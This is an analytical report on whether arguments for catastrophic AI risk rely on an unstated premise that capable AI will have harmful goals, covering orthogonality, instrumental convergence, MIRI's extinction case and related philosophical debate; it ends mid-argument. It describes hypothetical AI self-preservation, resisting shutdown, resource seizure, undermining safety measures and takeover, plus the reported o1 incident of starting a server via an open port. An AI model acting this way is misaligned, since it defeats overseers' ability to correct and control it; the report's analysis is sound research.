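# The hidden misalignment premise in arguments that AI able to achieve hard goals is dangerous

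## The claim and the terms it uses

Some arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe concern criminals or governments who would use AI to do harm, and others concern accidents. In another prominent family of arguments, developers build an AI system to be very good at getting things done, and the system ends up acting against people, perhaps even taking control away from them or killing them.

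Many arguments in this family start from competence. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the idea a memorable form in answers to questions from the public, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." In his next sentence Hawking added a condition. A superintelligent AI will be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, he wrote, and we are in trouble "if those goals aren't aligned with ours". Without that condition, the argument has two lines:

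> An AI can reliably achieve hard goals.
>
> Therefore it is dangerous.

As it stands, this argument is logically invalid, because its premise could be true and its conclusion false. Suppose a health ministry could commission either of two AI systems to rid a country of malaria. Both are equally able to find new drugs when the parasite grows resistant, get supplies past a blocked port, and recover when a plan fails. The first system aims for what the ministry wants, which is a healthy population that is free of malaria and still runs its own affairs. The second aims only for zero parasites. Since people carry the parasite, a country with no people would meet that goal as well as a healthy one. Both systems can reliably achieve hard goals, but only the second is dangerous to the people in the country.

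Someone may doubt that anybody could build the benign system. The doubt may be justified, but it is a further claim and needs its own evidence. The bare argument lacks a premise of this kind:

> The system's goals are ones whose achievement harms people.

"Achievement" has to cover the means as well as the end. Having more decimal places of pi harms nobody, but what a machine does to obtain them might well harm people. The premise also need not be certain. A substantial chance that a very capable system has goals whose achievement would harm people is enough to call it dangerous, as long as there is some reason to think the chance is substantial. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) also distinguish being capable of harm from doing it. In one of the ways *AI Survival Stories* describes for humanity to survive extremely powerful AI, the AI's goals keep it from doing the harm.

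A defender can supply the premise in three ways. One is to derive it from competence, by arguing that any system able to achieve hard goals will do things that harm people, whatever its goals are. If that argument worked, we could reach the conclusion without knowing anything about how developers train AI.

Another way to support the misalignment premise is to argue that developers have no reliable way to give a system the goals they intend. A capable system will then probably have the wrong goals, and its competence will make the error harmful. This is a reasonable claim, but it is a separate one about engineering, and critics can fairly ask for it to be stated and defended.

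The last way to introduce the premise is by equivocating on a word. Suppose a writer defines "wanting" as nothing more than bringing about an outcome despite obstacles. In that sense, the benign malaria system wants the outcome the ministry chose. If readers then take "it wants things" to mean that the system has purposes of its own, at odds with the ministry's, they have accepted the premise that it has harmful goals without any argument for it.

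### Competence, goals and misalignment

Outcome competence is the ability to bring about a specified hard result reliably, across many starting conditions and despite obstacles. A strong chess program is competent in this sense at winning chess games, because it wins from many positions against opponents trying to stop it. Goal content is what a system aims for, as distinct from how well it achieves it. If a programmer reversed the sign of the score the chess program uses to rank positions, the program would use much the same search to look for ways to lose.

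In this report, saying that an AI has a goal does not imply that it has feelings. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung prefers a deflationary notion of goals, on which saying that a system has a goal is a way of describing a pattern in its behaviour.

An alignment target is the goal or disposition that developers are trying to give an AI. Some developers want a system that follows the instructions of a particular person or group, while others want one that acts on human values more broadly. *How to specify an alignment target* divides the work into three steps: settling on a high-level idea, writing a specification that the public could debate, and translating it into a form that a training process can use. The essay's example is an assistant that the AI company Anthropic trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's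 outputs to train it. Anthropic wanted the assistant to be helpful and harmless, but trained it without a written specification. Part of what developers intend can therefore be missing from what they train on, regardless of what the system then learns.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its developers or users intend. Writers differ on what counts as misalignment. Thorstad (2026) collects several definitions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use it for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.

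The choice of definition matters for the missing premise. Misalignment is always harmful under the DeepMind definition, but under the others it can be trivial, such as Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Showing that AIs will be misaligned in this looser sense therefore doesn't show that they will hurt anyone. The conclusion requires catastrophic misalignment, the kind that would lead a capable AI to disempower or kill people.

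The word "dangerous" can also mislead, because it may mean only "dangerous in the wrong hands", as it does when applied to high explosives. In that sense, competence alone is almost enough to make an AI dangerous. Even a perfectly obedient malaria system would be dangerous under a dictator's control. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that outdoes humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They argue that an aligned AGI pursues the goals of the people who control it, so it will work towards bad outcomes if those people are thoughtless or malicious. They regard both this and takeover by a misaligned AGI as serious risks.

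The dangers of misuse and misalignment need separate arguments. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by who the adversary is, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Misuse depends on a fair degree of alignment, since, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe, people cannot carry out a plan with a machine that does not do what they want. Defenders of the competence argument and their critics disagree about whether the AI itself would act against people, so evidence that bad actors could do terrible things with an obedient AI does not bear on their dispute.

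### The orthogonality thesis

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) proposes two theses about how intelligence relates to motivation. One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake, can in principle vary independently, so that almost any degree of the first could go with almost any of the second. For example, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about maximising the number of paperclips.

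Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to outcome competence. The thesis is hard to deny under this definition, because a search for effective plans can serve any goal it is given. Bostrom allows small exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long.

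The thesis opposes the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be wise and kind. Some philosophers have defended a version of that view, arguing that a system superior to us in every kind of reasoning would be superior in moral reasoning too. Dung replies that knowing what one ought to do is different from caring about it. A superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and go on making paperclips, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, and a change would usually mean fewer paperclips. He finds some support in reinforcement learning, where engineers specify a reward function and the system learns to score highly on it. Engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, including a badly chosen one, and some game-playing systems have ended up circling endlessly to collect points. Dung leaves open whether this holds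 for systems with the range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility, and that it does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects humans. In his conclusion, he accepts that people might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare. The thesis therefore allows both malaria systems. A critic who says that competence alone does not make a system dangerous is relying on orthogonality, because the benign system is possible only if great competence can be combined with good goals. So we cannot infer from the thesis that the goals will be bad.

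Bostrom adds that a superintelligence devoted to the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than a benevolent one. This claim about likelihood depends on how AIs are made, and orthogonality does not support it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes it, calling paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Even if that is correct about the systems people will actually build, it would not rule out the possibility that Bostrom asserted. Dung, who defends orthogonality, also says the thesis leaves open how hard it is to design advanced AI with morally appropriate goals.

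People do confuse the two questions. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three claims that are all called the orthogonality thesis: that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is possible, that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and that intelligence and motivation are almost wholly independent, so that friendly AI would be a fluke. The essay attributes the confusion partly to the papers' wording. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, for instance, Armstrong sets out to show that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, but also writes that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals, which a reader can easily take as a statement about probabilities. In a small poll that the essay reports, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals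 have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. These samples are too small to show how common the stronger reading is, and the first question was ambiguous. Whatever people take the thesis to mean, getting from "possible" to "likely" requires evidence about how goals arise in real systems, or an argument that most of the goals a system might have are harmful.

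### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's other thesis seems better suited to this purpose because it is about what agents would do. Its forerunner is the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), he set out to show that AI systems with harmless goals may still do harm. He identified several "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

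His example, in a 2008 talk that he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that plays chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and says he does not care what the goal is. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so being off is a very poor outcome by its own measure, and it will act to prevent it. It also has reason to improve its own algorithms if it can, because it would then play better. It will protect its goal from alteration, since a future version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. And it will try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

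Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis: certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. A modest goal is not necessarily a safeguard, because an agent that has made the 32 paperclips it wanted could keep using resources to recheck the count, provided that it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing it cared about by using them. Bostrom also notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot easily gather resources or that has rivals of similar power.

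Together, the theses still rely on an assumption about the system's goals, even though they seem to lead from competence to harm without supposing that the machine is malevolent. Omohundro says in his talk that systems will seek resources and that "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them. The quoted clause describes what the system values. The benign malaria system also has reason to keep running and to secure supplies, but it would not do so at the population's expense, because its goals include the population's welfare and freedom.

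Thorstad finds a similar gap in Bostrom's formulation, which moves from the claim that certain means would help an agent reach its goal to the claim that the agent will pursue them. He notes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

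Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic, and concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he too holds that the argument for catastrophe needs further premises. One is that it is hard to be very confident, before deploying an AI, that training has removed the tendency to seek power. Another is that a superhuman AI that values power poses a catastrophic risk. Orthogonality is used only to support the first of these premises, and only together with the claim that it is difficult to give an AI the right values. That claim is much the same as the separate claim about how AIs are made, and Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard.

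## How defenders state the argument

The argument's best-known defenders have published versions much longer than two lines. In the reconstructions of those versions below, italics mark the step that brings in wrong goals.

### From hard tasks to wanting

Earlier writers had predicted AI that pursued goals, so in 2023 some people were reassured that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, were capable but did not seem to want anything. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), pointed out in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that LLMs were also bad at long projects, such as a novel feat of engineering or a series of books with lots of foreshadowing. He claimed that this weakness and the apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

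Soares reasons that long projects go wrong in ways nobody foresees. A system that changed its target at every setback would not reliably reach its original one, so a system that does reach it must keep turning back towards it. Soares describes such a system as wanting the outcome "in the behaviorist sense", by which he means only that it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what goes on inside it. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

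The argument in the post runs roughly as follows:

1. To bring about a hard, long-horizon result, a system must keep reorienting towards some target despite obstacles.
2. A system that does this wants the target in the behaviourist sense.
3. *The target need not be the one its developers trained it for or asked for, and it is very unlikely to be exactly what they intended.*
4. A system with an unintended target will treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle.
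5. So nobody should build such systems until developers know how to give them proper targets.

The benign malaria system satisfies the first two lines, which gives nobody reason to fear it. The danger first appears in line 3, which Soares introduces as a second claim, "supported here by even less argument" than the one before.

That line combines a weak claim with a stronger one. The weak claim is that the target could differ from the trained one, which is a claim about possibility, much like the orthogonality thesis. The stronger claim, that an exact match is very unlikely, is a prediction about how training works, and the post supports it only with an analogy to human evolution. Even that prediction is weaker than the argument needs, since a target that differs slightly from the intended one might endanger nobody. Soares evidently means a larger difference, because he expects "a tangled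 web of correlates" of the intended goal, but he does not argue that such a web would lead the system to act against people in any serious way.

He closes by advising against building these machines "until we do know how to load proper targets in there". A machine with proper targets would be just as good at getting round obstacles, so the advice makes sense only if the danger depends on the machine's targets.

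A later reviewer of the post on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, made much the same observation. The reviewer wrote that the post reads like an argument for doom and had confused people in the comments, though nothing in it proves that we are doomed and Soares may never have claimed that it did. The reviewer listed some ways to avoid that outcome. An AI might want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, with integrity taking priority when the two conflict. Developers might shape the AI's desire to finish the task so that turning on people would not appeal to it in new situations. Or they might decline to build AIs that pursue long-horizon goals on their own. Only the last option gives up any competence; an AI with integrity, for example, could be as persistent as the AI Soares describes.

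### Wrong goals as a separate premise

MIRI later set out its position at length in *The Problem* (2025). It concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, and it concludes that if researchers build ASI with anything like the field's current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term. The numbered sections of the document correspond closely to premises:

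1. AI progress will not stop at human level, and is likely to produce ASI soon after reaching it.
2. ASI is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behaviour.
3. *ASI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.*
4. An ASI with the wrong goals would have reason to wipe out humanity and would be able to do it.
5. So, unless people stop its development, the likely result is extinction.

The second premise repeats Soares's first claim, in places almost word for word. MIRI calls long-horizon problem-solving "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour, which it defines as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans at once when someone blocks them. MIRI then grants the critics' main point in passing, saying that an AI that stubbornly returns to its target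 is "a good thing if the AI's goals are good" and extremely dangerous if its goals aren't what developers intend.

MIRI's next paragraphs are easier to misread. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, MIRI writes, a person standing in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and the persistence that makes the AI useful will also make it want to stop people from interfering. In context, this illustrates what happens when the goals are wrong, though quoted alone it sounds like an argument that competence itself is dangerous. It should be read in context, because the claim is false of some goals. The benign malaria system, for example, aims for a country that runs its own affairs, and locking the ministry out would defeat that aim. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has made a different argument, closer to the unconditional claim, that the danger lies in the plans themselves.

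MIRI argues for the wrong-goals premise in a separate section, on separate grounds. Developers grow modern AIs through training rather than designing their workings, so they cannot see or precisely shape what a system ends up aiming for. MIRI also thinks that current techniques reward outward behaviour without determining the goals behind it, and that the companies are not making a serious effort on the problem. It distinguishes outer alignment, which is picking the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the AI. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem, because the choice of goal matters only if developers can give the AI the goal they choose.

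None of these grounds is a fact about how competent the AI is. MIRI comes closest to connecting them to competence when it says that docility and agreement about goals "don't come for free with high capability levels". If so, competence would not make the goals good, but it might or might not make them bad. MIRI also expects that there are ways in principle to build AI without these defects, so its third premise describes the state of engineering and could become false.

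Like Soares, MIRI must still show that unintended goals would be deadly, and it argues this in the fourth section. An ASI whose goals have nothing to do with humans would have uses for the matter and energy that keep us alive. It might also see people as a threat, since they could build a rival ASI with different goals, or it might make the Earth uninhabitable with the waste heat of its industry. To show that we should expect such goals, MIRI adds that most of the goals an ASI could have would be very bad for us.

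Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argue similarly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In the supplement's section *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they ask what it would take for an AI to cure various diseases. They are unsure about Alzheimer's, which a few simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure, but curing ageing seems to them to require a dogged, strategic, goal-oriented system. They expect AIs to become more driven because companies will keep pushing for AIs that can solve such problems.

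Yudkowsky and Soares cite an incident with OpenAI's o1 model as a sign that this has begun. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) recounts that testers asked the model to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but had mistakenly left one of the servers off. The model found an open port, started the server and completed the challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The incident is decent evidence that such training produces persistence, but it is not evidence of a wrong goal, because o1 was persisting at the task people had given it.

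At this point Yudkowsky and Soares leave the discussion of the AI's goals for the next chapter, "You don't get what you train for". The supplement to that chapter contains perhaps the clearest marker of the missing premise in this literature. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they suppose that companies have grown a smart and persistent AI, and write, "What happens next depends on what the AI steers toward." They then say that the AI probably won't steer toward anything good. Someone who accepts everything before that claim has accepted only that the AI is competent.

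Their reason is that many different motivations lead to the same good performance in training. In another part of the supplement, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth, regular arm movements, bright colours, or its owner's approving looks, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. If the AI then became much smarter, nobody could predict what it would do from the fact that it had painted the barn.

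Yudkowsky and Soares move from strange goals to catastrophe in the following chapter. They write in *Instrumental Convergence* that certain means, such as securing resources and removing competitors, are useful for "almost" any goal. They stress the "almost" because they think a smarter-than-human AI that deeply cares about people is possible. Their gloomy forecast is for superintelligences that do not care about us at all.

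Other readers have found the premise easily. *IABIED Book Review* breaks the book's case into four claims: that intelligence is powerful and potentially dangerous, that people will probably build ASI soon, that aligning it is extremely difficult, and that a misaligned ASI would cause human extinction. The review then concentrates on the difficulty of alignment, because the reviewer thinks well-informed critics dispute that claim most.

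### Misalignment as the default

Cappelen and colleagues begin from a much shorter argument, in which goals do not appear:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. *If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.*
3. So AI systems will destroy humanity.

This argument is logically valid, unlike the argument from "it can reliably achieve hard goals" to "it is dangerous", because its second premise supplies what that argument lacks. By "extremely powerful", Cappelen and colleagues mean having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so the first premise is only about what AIs could do. The second is about what they will do, so it must include an assumption about their goals. Spelled out, the second premise is that the goals of these AIs will not keep them from destroying humanity, that people will not manage to stop them, and that nothing else will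 either.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss the AIs' goals only when they turn to ways the argument could fail, which they call survival stories. The first premise would be false if science hit a barrier before AI became extremely powerful, or if humanity banned the research. The second would be false if the AIs' goals kept them from destroying us (the alignment story), or if people could reliably detect and disable the AIs that meant to (the oversight story). The paper compares these stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but humanity survives if any one of them stops the danger.

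In this layout, humanity is destroyed if no story comes true. Anyone who grants that AI will become extremely powerful must then argue for alignment or oversight, or accept the conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues present this as an advantage because it puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk, who must explain how humanity will survive. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh also describes it as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and she finds the reversal refreshing.

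In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc complains that the paper seems to assume a "default path" to destruction, which alignment techniques then have to prevent. He also notes that one could negate each survival story to get a list of "doom stories" instead. The two lists have the same logical content, but anyone who put "the AIs' goals will not keep them from destroying humanity" on a list of doom stories would have to defend it as a premise.

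The layout also affects the estimated probability of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues calculate it by multiplying together the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every story an even chance gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. This method counts any way of surviving that is missing from the list as destruction. Dung raised this in his commentary, giving the example of a world with many superhuman AIs in which the aligned ones restrain the rest. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they are happy to add this as a fifth story. If it also had an even chance, the estimate would halve to about 3%. They agree that in principle their method gives an upper bound, though they doubt that it overestimates by much.

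Another example shows how much the result depends on alignment. An imaginary "alignment fan" gives a 10% chance to a scientific barrier, 20% to a ban, 50% to alignment and 40% to oversight, which makes the probability of destruction 21.6%. Raising the figure for alignment to 90%, with the others unchanged, lowers that probability to about 4.3%, which is below 5%, the paper's example of a significant risk.

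They do give reasons to doubt the alignment story. They find existing alignment techniques uninspiring, and they argue that companies will build AI workers to serve one company against its competitors, so the AIs will have goals that conflict with some people's goals. AIs and humans will also compete for scarce resources and control. If an AI had no interest in us and left, its developers would go back to work on one they could use. Svarc answers that the points about conflict and competition need "unstated bridging premises" to support the conclusion that AI will destroy humanity. Nation states, for example, have conflicting goals and put some people's welfare above others', but that alone gives us little reason to expect them to destroy humanity.

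Cappelen and colleagues respond that they are sympathetic, but that while states deter one another, a superintelligent AI might have no reason to fear human retaliation. They add that they meant their challenges only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it will fail. The paper claims only that this probability is below the 90% a strong optimist would give it. That claim is easier to defend than the statement that extremely powerful AIs "will" destroy humanity.

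The paper sets a low bar for alignment in another respect. Cappelen and colleagues say humanity could survive if AIs were merely indifferent to it, for instance because they cared only about obscure mathematics. They mean that such AIs would have no goal of destroying humanity, even as a means to something else. This is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the issue with superintelligence is indifference, because they use the word differently. The indifferent AI they fear places no value on people, and destroys them because it has other uses for what they need to live. Both accounts therefore need more than a mismatch between the AI's goals and ours. The mismatch has to give the AI a reason to get rid of us, or to ignore what its projects do to us.

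### What the short versions leave out

The premise about wrong goals is easy to find in the long versions of the argument. Soares presents it as a separate claim, and MIRI gives it a section heading. People tend to leave it out when they shorten the argument.

*IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. That qualification stands in for the missing misalignment premise, because the book argues that current techniques do not let developers choose an AI's goals. The book's title omits the qualification. AI Frontiers' summary spends several paragraphs on why training may not produce the intended goals, but it states the book's conclusion only by repeating the title.

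MIRI sometimes does the same in *The Problem*. Near the beginning it says that the underlying reason AI is so dangerous is that progress will not stop at human level, a point about capability alone. Later it writes, "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies." Taken literally, that would include an ASI that cared about people, but MIRI does not mean this, since shortly afterwards it asks for a halt to progress towards ASI "until ASI can be made alignable". Cappelen and colleagues' short form is the two-premise argument itself. Their abstract mentions goals only in describing the survival stories, so anyone who repeats just the two premises will leave goals out.

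So critics are right that the slogans leave out the misalignment premise, but mostly wrong to say the same of the texts behind them. Slogans have to be short, so the omission is no reason to suspect concealment, but it matters in practice. If a laboratory found a dependable way to give an AI the goals its developers intend, then under MIRI's full argument there would no longer be a reason to expect extinction, however capable AI became. Someone who knew only the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it could not tell that the discovery mattered.

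## Whether "intelligence" and "wanting" change meaning within the argument

A premise can also get into an argument without anyone writing it down, if a word changes its meaning between one line and the next. Logicians call this equivocation. A textbook example runs:

> A feather is light.
>
> Whatever is light cannot be dark.
>
> So a feather cannot be dark.

Each premise sounds true, but "light" refers to weight in one and colour in the other. We can test for equivocation by giving the suspect word the same meaning throughout and checking whether the premises are still true. Here, either meaning makes one premise false. If "light" means "weighing little", plenty of light things are dark, and if it means "pale", a crow's feather is not light.

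Critics of arguments for AI catastrophe have said that "intelligence" and "wanting" change meaning within those arguments. An ambiguous word does not undermine an argument if one of its meanings makes all the premises true. An author can also add a premise that connects the two meanings, but that premise then needs defending.

### General and instrumental intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct what they call the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's survival:

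1. Superintelligent AI could realistically arrive, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

They call line 1 the singularity claim and line 2 the orthogonality thesis. They accept both on a charitable reading, but think no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both true.

They argue that "intelligence" in the singularity claim has to mean general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities to a much higher degree. They take this from Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, the word means what they call instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given goal. An agent with only this skill would never ask whether the goal was worth pursuing.

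If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon find the orthogonality thesis doubtful. Humans are generally intelligent, and they sometimes change their goals for ethical reasons. Someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a machine that reasons far better than we do from doing the same.

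Müller and Cannon find the singularity claim doubtful if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both lines. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world outside the board. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off, is dangerous only because it has begun to think about electricity, computing power and the people who might interfere. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving from one frame to a wider one, which they regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes.

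Müller and Cannon illustrate the dilemma with an imaginary Go program that is far better than today's. The standard argument requires this program to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing a human hurts. Müller and Cannon think the line between these thoughts is arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can work out that its power supply is relevant to its goal would not also work out that it should examine the goal.

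### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both lines. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since humans can, but doubts that reflection would change them. Like Dung, he expects an AI to judge a new goal by the one it already has, so an AI that makes paperclips would nearly always reject the goal of preserving ecosystems instead.

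Häggström also describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and offers it a bargain. If the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, its captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Otherwise, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The paperclip maker rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips. It has reflected on its final goal and replaced it, but all of its reasoning served the original goal. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as a different kind of thing.

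On the Go program, he distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine. In the weaker sense, the machine can consider whether the thought is true, and in the stronger sense, it can also conclude that it is. Every thought that Müller and Cannon list is accessible in the weaker sense. But greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the stronger sense, because intelligent machines avoid false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The program might consider the claim that killing all humans has "negative utility", other things being equal. If "utility" means Go games won, the claim is false. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program can conclude that the claim is true and still have no reason to act on it.

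Müller and Cannon foresaw this kind of reply. They discuss a machine that knows what is right but has no motivation to do it, and say that anyone who adds this assumption no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. This is puzzling, because a machine that understands ethics perfectly and still pursues a bad goal is the kind of machine the thesis allows.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The source of the disagreement became clearer when the two philosophers shared their paper with readers of LessWrong. They interpreted the orthogonality thesis as saying that an agent cannot even consider certain thoughts. One example was that the most overall utility is better than the least, by which they meant that a world with a lot of pleasure is better than one with a lot of pain. One reader answered that agents can consider any thought without being moved by it. Another, a moral realist, pointed out that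 the thesis says intelligence can be combined with any goals, not that it can be combined with any beliefs about ethics. Both readers were right about the thesis as Bostrom states it.

One reader offered a human example. Suppose you learn that everybody you know is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious simulations, and that the real people will be tortured forever unless White wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe whoever was playing Black, protect your own life and seek any power that might help. You would be appalled if somebody suggested that other things were more important than the game. The example shows that a generally intelligent mind can be this single-minded, but not that it could value Go for its own sake, since you would want White to win for the sake of your family and everyone else.

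Readers also questioned the evidence from people who change their goals. A person raised to make paperclips might stop after leaving home because he had only made them to please his parents. He would have given up a means but kept the goal it served. The authors conceded that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another. Still, this explanation is rather convenient, since it can reinterpret any apparent change of goals as a change of means.

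Häggström admits a similar weakness in his reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a brilliant paperclip maker could not see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This answer assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he is defending.

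Häggström therefore takes seriously one way he could be wrong. There might be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent might be able to learn them, and learning them might compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three are true, a superintelligent paperclip maker will probably abandon paperclips. He is sceptical but does not rule this out, so the possibility lowers his estimate of the danger without removing it. Dung later argued that people who infer good goals from the supposed link between moral judgement and motivation misunderstand what that link implies.

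Even the Tall Order would not guarantee our survival. Häggström notes that if the true morality required only maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence would have reason to rearrange our matter into something that produced pleasure more efficiently. He also credits Armstrong with the idea of an intermediate case, in which reflection leads an AI to settle on one of several possible sets of goals. Developers would then have less freedom to choose an AI's goals, and would need to give it initial goals that reflection would turn into good ones.

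### Whether one meaning of "intelligence" will do

"Intelligence" can have the same meaning in both lines of the argument if it is defined as skill at achieving goals across a very wide range of situations, including the ability to understand whatever bears on them. A superintelligence would then understand ethics, if only because it would have to predict people who care about ethics. The breadth of its intelligence would make it hard to control, as the singularity claim requires, but would not force it to replace its goal with a better one. Müller and Cannon's own example of a general illustrates this. She keeps revising her view of what matters on the battlefield, and may even lose a battle to win the war, without ever asking whether her country should be fighting.

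The charge of equivocation therefore fails, but it exposes an assumption that the standard argument leaves out, which is that reflection will not reliably lead an AI to good goals. The assumption is plausible, and the fact that minds sometimes change their goals is not enough reason to reject it. A LessWrong reader remarked that an AI able to change its goals might be more dangerous, because developers could predict its goal perfectly and then watch it adopt another. The change would protect us only if it led to better goals. The authors themselves wondered whether the standard argument rested on an unexamined view of moral reasoning.

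They also wrote that people who rely on instrumental intelligence need to explain what it would be in the machines we are actually building, and that the standard theory of rational choice does not provide this explanation. The argument about paperclips does not provide it either. Häggström's paperclip maker has a single final goal that it can consult whenever it likes, and whether trained AIs have anything of the kind is an empirical question.

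Shifting from "possible" to "likely", which *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls a "switcheroo", weakens the argument more than changing the meaning of "intelligence" does. Even if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout, the two premises show only that some risk exists, not how large it is.

### Christiano's objection

The word "wanting" causes more trouble, because in Soares's behaviourist sense it means only bringing an outcome about despite obstacles. In the comments under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that this was not the kind of wanting that arguments about AI risk require. He called it "a semantic motte and bailey", an expression for defending a modest claim under challenge and relying on a bolder one the rest of the time. The argument he had in mind goes roughly like this:

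> A system that reliably achieves a hard result wants that result.
>
> A system that wants something will undermine people's tests and safety measures.
>
> So a system that reliably achieves hard results will undermine people's tests and safety measures.

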